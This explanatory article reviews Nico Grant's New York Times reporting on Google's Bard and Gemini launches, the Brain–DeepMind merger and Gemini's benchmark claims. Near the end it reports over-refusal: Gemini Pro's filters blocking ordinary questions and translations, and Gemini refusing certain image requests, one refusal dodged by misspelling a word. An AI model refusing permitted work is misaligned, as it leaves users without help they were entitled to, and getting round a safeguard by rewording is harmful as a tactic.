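# Nico Grant's New York Times coverage of Google's Bard and Gemini launches, 2023 to 2024

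## Nico Grant and the reports of alarm at Google over ChatGPT

Nico Grant is a former technology reporter who covered Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for The New York Times from 2022 to April 2025. During that time, Google was trying to answer ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories that April and launched the Gemini family of models in December. Grant reported on all of this, often with his Times colleague Cade Metz. Their stories described Google as a rich, technically strong company that had been surprised by a smaller rival and was hurrying to catch up.

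Grant came to the Times from Bloomberg News, where he had covered Google since early 2021, according to the hiring announcement published by Talking Biz News, a business journalism site. At Bloomberg he broke news about allegations of discrimination and sexual harassment in Google's research division, and before that he wrote about business technology companies such as Oracle and Salesforce. He probably already had sources among Google's researchers, and his Times stories rely heavily on internal documents and on people who spoke without permission. *NY Times biz reporter Grant departs* (Roush, 2025) quotes his farewell post, in which he wrote of chasing "other dreams outside of journalism". Tripp Mickle, whose hiring the Times had announced together with Grant's, took over the beat, according to *Mickle to take on Google/Alphabet beat at NY Times* (Roush, 2025).

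As a news reporter, Grant had no column in which to call a Google product weak or a plan reckless. A news reporter can still judge a company's claims by choosing which facts go near the top, whom to quote, which verbs to use, and whether to attribute a statement to a source or make it in the newspaper's own voice. In December 2022, Grant and Metz recalled that a Google engineer had "claimed" that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, then added, "This was not true." They cited no expert because they regarded the point as settled. They were more careful about Google's prospects, writing that "experts believe" the company could struggle and "some fear" an upheaval. Headlines are poorer evidence of a reporter's view because editors usually write them, and a newspaper that reprints a Times story under licence may replace the headline and shorten the text.

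### Large language models and Google's caution

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to generate text of its own. The model is a kind of neural network, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2025) describes in *The Future of Search* as a computational structure that learns from examples and does not depend on detailed programming. During training, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. This process does not check whether a sentence is true, so a fluent answer can be false. The model also learns the prejudices in its source text.

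Much of this technology came from Google. In 2017 its researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design that relates all the words in a sentence to one another, however far apart they are. MacKenzie gives the example of a sentence about an animal that did not cross the street "because it was too tired". Google Translate had been matching "it" to the street, a mistake the Transformer was much less likely to make. The design also let computers do more of the work in parallel, which made much larger models practical. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recognised its value as soon as the paper came out, and OpenAI built on it.

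Google announced its own conversational model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in 2021. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), that engineers had run into the limits of Google Assistant and trained LaMDA specifically for dialogue. Most people who had heard of LaMDA knew it through Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed it was sentient. Fortune (2023) reported that Google dismissed him in the summer of 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy after he published transcripts of his conversations with the model.

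Google had been holding such systems back for some time. In 2020 it announced an earlier chatbot, Meena, and then judged it too risky to release, three people told the Times for an April 2023 story that appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google was also reluctant to let employees write critically about these systems. Later in 2020 it stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, its leading researchers on AI ethics, from publishing a paper that warned of abusive and discriminatory output from large language models. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper on the security and privacy risks of the biggest models.

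Accounts differ on which worry mattered most. LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was public relations, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Nemade said Google's leaders were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had prodded into racist posts. Pichai's explanation has changed over time. Asked on Hard Fork in March 2023 how far safety had delayed Bard, he replied "It's tough to say" and talked about the difficulty of fitting a product to its users. By 2025 he was more definite, saying that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time", as quoted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). In April 2026 he said on a podcast that Google had withheld LaMDA over quality and safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back,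 Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). The later explanation makes Google look better, though the Meena episode gives it some support.

Chatbots also posed a risk to Google's revenue. Its search engine makes money from advertisements beside the results, and users who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on them. Grant and Metz put advertising at more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the previous year. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up building similar technology, told them that Google had "a business model issue". The argument is plausible, but it came from outsiders. Grant and Metz cited no memo or current employee to show that Google had held LaMDA back to protect its advertising, and wrote only that the company "may be reluctant" to replace search with a chatbot.

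### The December 2022 report

Grant and Metz published "A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business" on 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Its central claim was that ChatGPT's release had led "Google's management" to declare a "code red", which the reporters compared to pulling the fire alarm. An unnamed Google executive described the company's efforts as make or break for its future.

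The best-sourced part of the story was its account of what Google was doing. Citing a memo and an audio recording obtained by the Times, Grant and Metz reported that Pichai had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Managers had moved teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content and abuse) and elsewhere to help build and release AI prototypes before a conference in May. Other employees had been told to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E. The reporters put "code red" in quotation marks but did not attribute the phrase to the memo, the recording or any speaker.

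Some of the outsiders Grant and Metz turned to had an interest in Google's decline. Awadallah's company, Vectara, was working on search technology. So was Neeva, whose head, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had once run Google's advertising business and welcomed an opening for competitors. Grant and Metz disclosed both men's positions, so readers could take them into account. Mitchell was the calmest source, although Google had pushed her out. She called Google Search "fairly conservative", and the reporters added that many experts expected the search engine to improve gradually rather than be overhauled.

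They also reported that Google was not behind in research, since its scientists had developed the technology at the heart of ChatGPT and it had already built a chatbot that "could rival" OpenAI's. The claim about the chatbot, LaMDA, was untested because Google had closed it to all but a few people, so nobody outside could properly compare the two. The story did establish that Google had let a smaller company reach the public first and was reorganizing in response.

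### The founders' return and the slide presentation

A month later, Grant (2023) gave much more detail about the response in *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. He reported that Google's founders, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, had met executives several times in December. The story ran on 20 January, the day Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. In the version reprinted by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of the meetings said that Page and Brin had reviewed the AI product strategy, approved plans and pitched ideas for putting chatbot features into search. Pichai had invited them. He later confirmed the outline on Hard Fork, saying that he had called the founders and held "a few meetings" with them, and that Brin had been spending time with the engineers. He also stressed that both had remained active as board members, whereas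 Grant had described them as mostly dropping in on experimental projects.

For Google's plans Grant had a slide presentation, which the Times had reviewed, and two unnamed people who knew of them. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The number sounds like a counter-attack on ChatGPT, but many of the items Grant listed had little to do with it:

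- an image generator and editor, Image Generation Studio
- a shopping try-on feature and a tool for displaying shoes in 3D
- a green-screen feature for YouTube and a wallpaper maker for Google's Pixel phone
- a tool that would summarise a video by generating a new one
- coding tools, and software with which other businesses could build AI prototypes

Some of this work must have begun before ChatGPT's release. A model that writes code or a tool for 3D shoes does not go from idea to launch plan in a few weeks, so the list probably mixed new projects with older ones that had become more urgent. Grant named the projects, so readers can at least see the mix.

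Grant reported that Google's slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks, and that the company expected more pressure from regulators over misinformation, harmful content and bias. For the chatbot search demonstration, Google prioritized getting facts right, ensuring safety and eliminating misinformation. It had what Grant called "a lower bar" for the other products, where it would try to curb hate and toxicity, danger and misinformation "rather than preventing them". For instance, it planned to block certain words to avoid hate speech.

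Grant did not put "lower bar" in quotation marks, so the phrase is his own, and it carries a judgment. Google was setting a different standard for products it meant to sell or give to the public within months, and a company spokeswoman, Lily Lin, did not dispute this in the statement Grant quoted. She said that Google was testing its technology internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe". It makes sense to demand more accuracy from a search engine than from a wallpaper maker, and a defender of Google could add that nobody in early 2023 knew how to stop a language model from ever producing a falsehood or an insult, so a promise to reduce such output was the realistic one.

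Grant again quoted a critic with a business interest, D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director who had co-founded a shopping search start-up. Sivakumar saw "a moment of significant vulnerability for Google". Grant also reported his view that the company had overcome challenges before and could use the AI it already had to stay competitive.

### Who declared the code red

The two stories differ on who declared the code red. In December Grant and Metz attributed it to Google's management. In January Grant wrote that "Pichai declared a 'code red,'" without giving a source; he cited the slides and the two people for the product plans in the next sentence. The more specific version spread quickly. The Economist, in *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?*, wrote that Pichai had "reportedly declared" one.

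Pichai denied declaring a code red when he appeared on Hard Fork, a Times podcast, at the end of March 2023. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and hosted the show with Times columnist Kevin Roose, asked what a code red was and how life at Google changed after Pichai declared it. Pichai laughed and said, "first of all, I did not issue a code red." He said he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency" and acknowledged that there were "people who have probably sent emails saying there is a code red". He suggested that employees who wanted to get things done might paraphrase him that way.

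This contradicts little beyond the January sentence. Pichai accepted that the phrase had probably circulated in company email, which fits the December wording, because "management" at Google includes many people besides the chief executive. He did not deny the meetings or the reassignment of teams. Fortune (2023) read the exchange the same way, noting that Pichai said he had not used the phrase but "didn't deny it happened". Newton also raised a Times report that Google had opened a "green lane" to speed up the review of new products. Pichai defended this as a way to remove bottlenecks and said the commitment to safety was unwavering.

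Later reporting supports the idea that the order came from Pichai, whatever words he used. In a recording quoted in the Times story of April 2023, Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, recalled Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, telling the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior research and safety executives, "This is the company priority." Walker also told the council that Pichai was pushing hard for release. The New York Times, in *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), called Pichai's decision "an edict" and wrote that the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. The dates agree with Grant's January account. Nine days after ChatGPT's release was Friday 9 December, and according to the slides, the council met less than two weeks after the release.

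Bloomberg's sources gave an account similar to the one in these Times stories. According to The Decoder's summary, Pichai was acting like a product manager, involving himself in individual features far below his rank, and the code red had led to dozens of projects to add generative AI to products. "We're throwing spaghetti at the wall," one employee said. Bloomberg's sources may have taken the phrase "code red" from the Times, but they are very unlikely to have relied on it for their descriptions of working conditions.

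Grant was therefore right about the alarm but, on the evidence he printed, too definite about who had sounded it. The New York Times wrote in its notes for the Pichai episode of Hard Fork that ChatGPT had "caused a 'code red' inside Google", which is consistent with the denial. Goldman still attributed the code red to Pichai in December 2025, in an article about a code red at OpenAI over competition from Gemini. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared that one himself in a memo to employees. Neither of the Times stories quotes such a memo from Pichai.

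## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023, a month after opening Bard to the public, Google announced it was combining its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, would be chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Google said the merger would help it make faster and more responsible progress, while The Times described it as a move by a company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

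### Two laboratories in one company

Google founded Brain in 2011, and by the time of the merger the team was part of Google Research. Jeff Dean led Brain, and its work, including the Transformer, contributed to Google's products and the wider field.

Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded DeepMind in 2010 with two colleagues who wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything the brain can do. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a Times feature that Grant co-wrote, traced how DeepMind ended up in the same company as Brain. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students auctioned their services to the technology industry. Google won with a bid of $44 million. DeepMind had also bid but dropped out early. Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would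 stay independent, which he thought would best keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After seeing what the large companies would pay for researchers, he decided he had to sell.

He and his co-founders set two conditions. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions. Google accepted them, offered $650 million and completed the purchase in 2014. The Next Web gives the reported price as £400 million, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

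Google had two AI laboratories partly because DeepMind's founders had bargained for independence from their new owner. The two also did different work. DeepMind was famous for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People inside Google typically saw it as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in the company's products, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. A former employee told Sifted, a European business publication, that the early premise was "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money." By Sifted's figures, DeepMind produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI research papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford.

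The protections DeepMind's founders had negotiated turned out to be weak. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller copy of the Times feature, describes the ethics board's first meeting, in August 2015, which Page, Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, warned that the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods, and Schmidt and Page told him the worry was overblown. The board never met again. In 2017 the founders, increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away. Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

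### What Google announced

Pichai and Hassabis set out the terms in *Google DeepMind*, a note to employees that the company also published. Hassabis would lead the development of Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Dean would become Google's chief scientist, serve both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and report to Pichai. He would also head the most important technical projects, beginning with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. Multimodal models work with images or sound as well as text.

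The rest of Google Research stayed separate from the new laboratory and reported to James Manyika, a senior vice president. It continued to work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI.

Google gave two reasons for the merger, speed and safety. Pichai wrote that combining the talent into one team, backed by Google's computing resources, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff much the same and added that the laboratory needed stronger collaboration and simpler decision-making. On safety, Pichai wrote that the unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

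The merger could plausibly speed up the work, since two groups that duplicate each other's research and compete for the same computers are usually slower than one. Neither man explained how it would make the systems safer. Hassabis announced a new scientific board, but its job was to oversee the progress and direction of research. Its leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was a DeepMind veteran who would also be running much of that research. The board was therefore not a substitute for the independent one that the founders had asked for in 2014.

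Neither note mentioned OpenAI, ChatGPT or Microsoft. The closest either came was Pichai's remark that "the pace of progress is now faster than ever before".

### How the Times explained it

The Times explained the merger with several months' hindsight, in stories published in August and December 2023. The August story, *Google tests an AI assistant that offers life advice* (Grant, 2023), is the better guide to Grant's own view because he wrote it alone. It opened with Google "locked in an accelerating competition" with Microsoft and OpenAI and looking for ways to "put a charge into" its research. The next sentence began, "So in April, Google merged DeepMind". With "so", Grant presented the competition as the cause of the merger, without attributing that explanation to anyone.

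*Google Updates Bard Chatbot With 'Gemini' A.I. as It Chases ChatGPT* (2023), published in The New York Times on 6 December, gave the same explanation in stronger words. The newspaper wrote that Pichai had combined the laboratories "as Google struggled to catch up with OpenAI", a month after Bard's release to middling reviews. It reported that the combined group had more than 2,000 researchers and engineers. It also noted that DeepMind had operated largely independently "for a decade" (nine years, strictly) and had tried to leave in 2017. That history makes the merger look like the end of DeepMind's independence, which Google's notes had not mentioned. The article also included Pichai's own view of Gemini as "the realization of the vision we had when we set up Google DeepMind".

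Other journalists had interpreted the merger the same way on the day it was announced. Alba and Love called it Google's "latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race". The Next Web connected it to the code red and said the two labs had developed a rivalry. In its short account of the merger, the Times offered little evidence for this interpretation beyond the order of events.

Alba and Love also reported a detail that the Times's December story left out. Pichai had described Dean's new position as an "elevated role", but two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Dean gained a grander title and a direct line to Pichai but lost command of the organization he had been running. DeepMind, which had tried to leave Google, thus supplied the leader of the combined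 group, while the head of Google Brain became an adviser and technical lead. Bloomberg's two sources were more useful than Google's announcement for working out who had won the internal rivalry.

### Why Google merged them when it did

The timing supports the Times's account. Google had kept the laboratories apart for nine years and combined them less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Hassabis has since accepted part of that account, acknowledging 2023 as a wake-up call in an interview described in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

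He also gave a more practical reason, a shortage of computing power. "Even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, he said, meaning two separate attempts to build a world-leading model. Training such a model ties up a huge number of specialized chips for weeks or months, so a company that divides its chips between two teams risks ending up with two second-best models. Hassabis was speaking almost three years after the merger and had an interest in making it look sensible, but his explanation fits what Google did in the meantime. In April 2024 Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining model-building teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, partly to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place".

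There are also signs that the merger was some time in the making:

- In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would stop reporting DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact, because other parts of the company were now using the technology.
- Hassabis wrote in his April note that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been working to coordinate their efforts "over recent months".
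- The Times's December story dated the start of work on Gemini to the beginning of 2023, and the line under its headline put it "more than eight months" before the launch. Either date falls before the merger.

The last of these suggests that the two laboratories began their shared project before they merged, though the Times did not make clear whether both had worked on Gemini from the start.

All three signs, however, date from after ChatGPT's release. They show that Google prepared the merger over a few months, but not that it had decided on one before November 2022. The merger had a good technical case, and the cost of training large models would probably have pushed the laboratories together eventually. Google merged them when it did because OpenAI had got ahead, which made it urgent to stop having two teams pursue the same goal separately.

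"Struggled to catch up" is a fair description of that, and more informative than Google's notes, but it is incomplete. A reader of the Times's December story would learn that Google was under pressure, but not why that pressure led to a merger rather than more hiring or a bigger budget. The shortage of computing power explains why, and makes Pichai's decision seem less reflexive.

### Research and safety after the merger

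Jeremy Kahn argued in Fortune, with reason, that a merger that was good for Google might not be good for the public. DeepMind had spent years on problems such as protein folding, with little pressure to turn its research into products, and its founders had wanted outsiders to oversee its most powerful technology. The new laboratory's first task, however, was to build models for Google to sell and use in its products. The day before the announcement, Bloomberg had reported employees' complaints that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms in its rush to catch up.

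In August 2023, Grant reported on documents showing that Google DeepMind was testing generative AI on at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, including giving life advice. In one sample prompt, a person who could not afford to attend a close friend's wedding asked how to tell her. Google's own AI safety experts had warned executives in December 2022 that people who took life advice from AI could suffer "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency". When Google launched Bard in March 2023, it barred the chatbot from giving medical, financial or legal advice.

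Grant wrote that the project marked a shift from Google's earlier caution. The inference is reasonable, but tests are weaker evidence of a shift than a product would be. He noted that Google might never use the tools, and a Google DeepMind spokesperson told him that isolated samples of evaluation data did not represent the company's plans. A careful company would also test an assistant on intimate questions before release, since people would certainly ask them. Contractors had assembled more than 100 experts with doctorates for the work, which does not suggest carelessness.

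DeepMind had its own safety researchers, but Google Research's Responsible AI teams stayed outside the merged laboratory for its first year, while it built and launched Gemini. Pichai moved them into the laboratory in April 2024 so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that closeness mattered, the teams lacked it during the first year, when Google was hurrying most.

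DeepMind has continued to lose its separate identity. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up daily control to become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Dean was leaving to start a new company. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was moving from London to Google's California headquarters. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

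The ban on military use has fared worst. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and a group of London staff began a union drive. The merger removed a practical obstacle to the agreement, because DeepMind's researchers were now building the same models that Google sold to all its customers and no longer had a separate technology to withhold from the military. But the merger is only part of the explanation. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and had let the ethics board lapse long before 2023, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements.

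## The Gemini launch and the claim to have passed GPT-4

The merged laboratory's first big project was Gemini, a family of models that Google launched on 6 December 2023. Google said the largest version had beaten GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, on most of the standard tests. Hardly anyone could check this claim, because Google did not release that version to the public until February 2024.

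### What Google launched and what it held back

In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) described three sizes of model:

- Ultra, the largest, was for "highly complex tasks". Selected customers and safety experts would try it before a wider release early in 2024.
- Pro, the middle size, began answering questions in Bard that day, in English. Cloud customers could use it from 13 December.
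- Nano was small enough to run on a phone. On Google's Pixel 8 Pro it summarized audio recordings and suggested replies in WhatsApp.

Metz and Grant's story for The New York Times distinguished what Google had announced from what it had released. The line under the online headline ended "But only parts of it are widely available." Metz and Grant also reported that Ultra would come the next year and that Bard would not yet get Gemini's ability to analyze images and sounds. They called the launch "another step in the ongoing race", whereas Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press called it Google's "next leap in artificial intelligence". In print, the Times story started on page B1 under a blander headline that did not mention a chase, *Google Unveils Update to Its Bard Chatbot* (2023).

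Metz and Grant did not say why Ultra was late. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google was still completing safety checks, including attacks on the model by outside testers, and Axios repeated that reason in *Google shows off Gemini, its latest bid to keep pace with OpenAI* (2023). A column in The Verge, *The end-of-year AI rush* (2023), suggested a different reason, as its writer had heard that Google shelved several in-person launch events because of concerns about the model's performance. Both reasons could be true, though the second rests on unnamed sources.

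Hassabis told the Times in an interview, "We're superhappy with Gemini's performance." He and Pichai told the reporters that Gemini gave more accurate answers than Google's earlier chatbot technology. Further down in the story, Google acknowledged that Gemini could still get facts wrong or "hallucinate", the usual term for a language model making things up.

Metz and Grant also reported a Google plan to win over OpenAI's customers, which Google had left out of its announcement. In November 2023, OpenAI's board forced out Sam Altman and took him back within days. During the uncertainty, Google Cloud drew up an offer that would let OpenAI's customers switch at the rate they were already paying and receive cloud credits as well. The reporters called this an attempt to "poach" the customers but gave no source for the plan. They ended the story with Pichai's opinion that the AI market was "so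 far from a zero-sum game". A company can believe that and still pursue a rival's customers, but the remark is hard to take at face value when it follows the account of the plan.

Metz and Grant wrote one sentence about GPT-4, reporting that Google had released test results "claiming" that the most powerful Gemini outperformed it "in several key areas". This wording was more guarded than Google's own account, in which Ultra beat the previous best results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, and it gave readers a reason to be wary. But Metz and Grant gave no scores, named no test and quoted nobody outside Google, so readers had no way to judge the claim.

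Other writers said a little more that day about how Gemini compared with OpenAI's models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought Gemini had matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4 but had not "blown it away", in a post quoted in *Hot take on Google Gemini and GPT-4* (2023). Casey Newton, who interviewed the same two executives for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, warned that he had not used the models, but judged that Pro was Google's answer to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model. The Times story did not include this comparison, which was useful to anyone about to open Bard.

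Metz and Grant were less careful about Gemini's skill with pictures. They wrote, without attribution, that it could answer a math problem containing shapes and images "in much the way a high school student would". Consumers could not yet try this. The example probably came from Google, since an executive had shown reporters Gemini correcting a student's math homework at a briefing the day before, according to Platformer.

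### How the test method changed the ranking

The score Google promoted most came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Ultra, with 90.0 percent, was the first model to outperform human experts on it. The benchmark's creators had put expert performance at 89.8 percent. *Gemini*, a technical report by Google's Gemini Team (2023), shows that the result depended heavily on how the testers asked the questions.

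The usual way to test the model is to show it five solved examples and have it answer the next question directly. Another way is to have it write out its reasoning first, which researchers call chain of thought, repeat this many times, and take the most common answer. The Gemini Team devised a method that combines the two, called "uncertainty-routed chain of thought". The model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agree, the testers use the majority answer; otherwise, they use the answer the model gives without written reasoning.

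If "enough" means 60 percent and 24 of the 32 chains end in B, the answer is B. If 12 end in B, 11 in C and 9 in D, no answer reaches 60 percent, so the model's direct answer is used, even if that is A. The team chose the actual threshold for each model using a separate set of questions. The method is based on the idea that written reasoning can make the answer worse when a model's chains disagree.

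| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, direct answer (published GPT-4 score) | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Direct answer, in the Gemini Team's comparison of methods | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| 32 chains, uncertainty-routed | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

GPT-4 led under every method except routing, which Google had just invented. GPT-4's 0.2-point lead on direct answers is effectively a tie, since it comes to fewer than 30 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. The other gaps are real. Routing raised Ultra's score by six points over its direct answers and GPT-4's by only three, enough to put Ultra ahead. The claim that Ultra outperformed human experts also depended on routing, because Ultra scored at least 4.8 points below the experts under every other method.

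In Google's defense, the team also tested GPT-4 with the new method and published the scores that favored GPT-4. Letting a model reason at length to get more out of it is also legitimate. But the main text of the report compared Ultra's 90.04 percent with a previous best of 86.4, which GPT-4 had scored with the simple five-example method. When both models use the new method, Ultra's lead falls from 3.6 points to 2.7. The launch post mentioned a "new benchmark approach" but did not say that GPT-4 was ahead under the old one.

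Many of Ultra's other leads over GPT-4 were slim. It scored 53.2 percent against 52.9 on a set of competition math problems, and 83.6 against 83.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its lead was larger on HumanEval, a programming test, where it scored 74.4 against 67.0. It clearly lost on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 87.8 against 95.3.

The Gemini Team then showed how little the HellaSwag result could be trusted. Ultra scored 96.0 with a different prompt and a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test's training questions. GPT-4 scored 92.3 with the same prompt. The team called for better benchmarks with no leaked data.

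Google also compared Ultra with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version that OpenAI was already selling, so the Times's description of GPT-4 as OpenAI's "latest technology" was slightly imprecise. Google's evidence on text supported Marcus's view that Ultra was roughly level with GPT-4. Its evidence on images was stronger, since Ultra beat GPT-4's image-reading version on every test that Google reported for both.

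Metz and Grant could have found the MMLU scores in the technical report, which Google referred readers to in its launch post. The report is long to read on deadline, but readers would have learned more from one more sentence saying that the ranking changed with the method than they did from the word "claiming".

### An independent test of Gemini Pro

Outsiders could test Pro, and within three weeks a group at Carnegie Mellon University and the start-up BerriAI had done so. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared Pro with OpenAI's models on ten datasets, giving each model the same prompts. The study could not include Ultra because Google had not released it.

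| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 65.2 | 67.8 | 80.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 67.5 | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.4 | 78.0 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 14.9 |

Akter and colleagues described Pro as close to GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly worse on English tasks. "Slightly" understates the gap on HumanEval, which was almost 15 points. Pro translated a little better than GPT-3.5 Turbo into the languages it handled, but it blocked so many requests that its average over all the languages was far lower, 21.7 against 40.0.

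The researchers also found that Gemini Pro picked the last option, D, much too often on multiple-choice questions. In a puzzle where three friends swap books three times, it mixed up two of the books after the second swap. With its safety filters on, it answered only 28 percent of the MMLU questions about human sexuality, so the researchers switched the filters off for the main comparison.

Google's own figures had put Pro just ahead of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, 71.8 to 70. Akter and colleagues thought that differences in prompts explained why their scores were lower. A gap of two or three points in either direction is weak evidence that one model is better, but Pro trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 15 points on MMLU and 16 on math. The Times had been right to stress availability, because the Gemini that people could use in December 2023 was about as good as the OpenAI model that Newton had named and well behind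 OpenAI's best.

### The demonstration video

Google published a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" alongside the models, in which the AI appeared to watch a person's hands and drawings and chat about them aloud. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. A TechCrunch writer admitted that it had weakened his doubts that Google could produce a serious competitor.

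The spoken conversation in Google's Gemini demo video did not take place as shown. Google had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, and a voice later read the prompts aloud for the video, Parmy Olson reported in a Bloomberg column quoted by OSNews. The note accompanying the video said only that Google had reduced the delay and shortened the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

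Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, defended the video at a conference held by Fortune (2023). "The video is completely real," she said, adding that the prompts and responses were real too. She had a point about the responses, and Google had explained its method in a blog post on launch day. Gemini also processes any video as a sequence of frames, so using stills was not outright fakery. But a person had picked the useful frames and written questions about them, and the video hid that work, so viewers thought they were seeing a machine follow events as they happened.

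Metz and Grant did not mention Google's video in their launch story, so they had nothing to correct about it. On the first day, the Times, like nearly everyone else, did not report how Google had made the video.

### Bard becomes Gemini

On 8 February 2024, just over a year after announcing Bard, Google renamed the chatbot Gemini. It also released Ultra in a paid version of the chatbot called Gemini Advanced. Liedtke (2024), for the Associated Press, described the free app as a way for people to "rely on technology instead of their own brains". Grant did not write the Times story on the change; the NZ Herald credits it to Metz alone.

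The February story repeated the claim about GPT-4 and seems to have introduced a mistake. In December, Metz and Grant had reported Pichai's view that Gemini wrote better code and summarized news articles more accurately than Google's previous technologies. In February, Metz wrote that Ultra outperformed GPT-4 in several areas, including code and news summaries, according to Google's test results. Google did have such a result for code, but the Gemini Team's table of scores has no GPT-4 score for summaries. A comparison with Google's older models was probably misreported as a comparison with OpenAI's.

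Anyone willing to pay could now test Ultra against GPT-4. A week later, Google introduced a newer model, Gemini 1.5.

### The suspended images of people

Two weeks after the name change, Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people. On 22 February, Grant reported the reason in a story that AllSides lists as *Google Chatbot’s A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms* (2024). The Bangkok Post reprinted it under a headline about the halt.

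A user asked Gemini for a German soldier in 1943, and it refused. He tried again with "soldier" misspelled and got several pictures of people of color in German uniforms, which he posted on X. The New York Times exchanged messages with the man, who would not give his full name. Other users complained that Gemini would draw Chinese or Black couples but not white ones. Google said generating a variety of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here".

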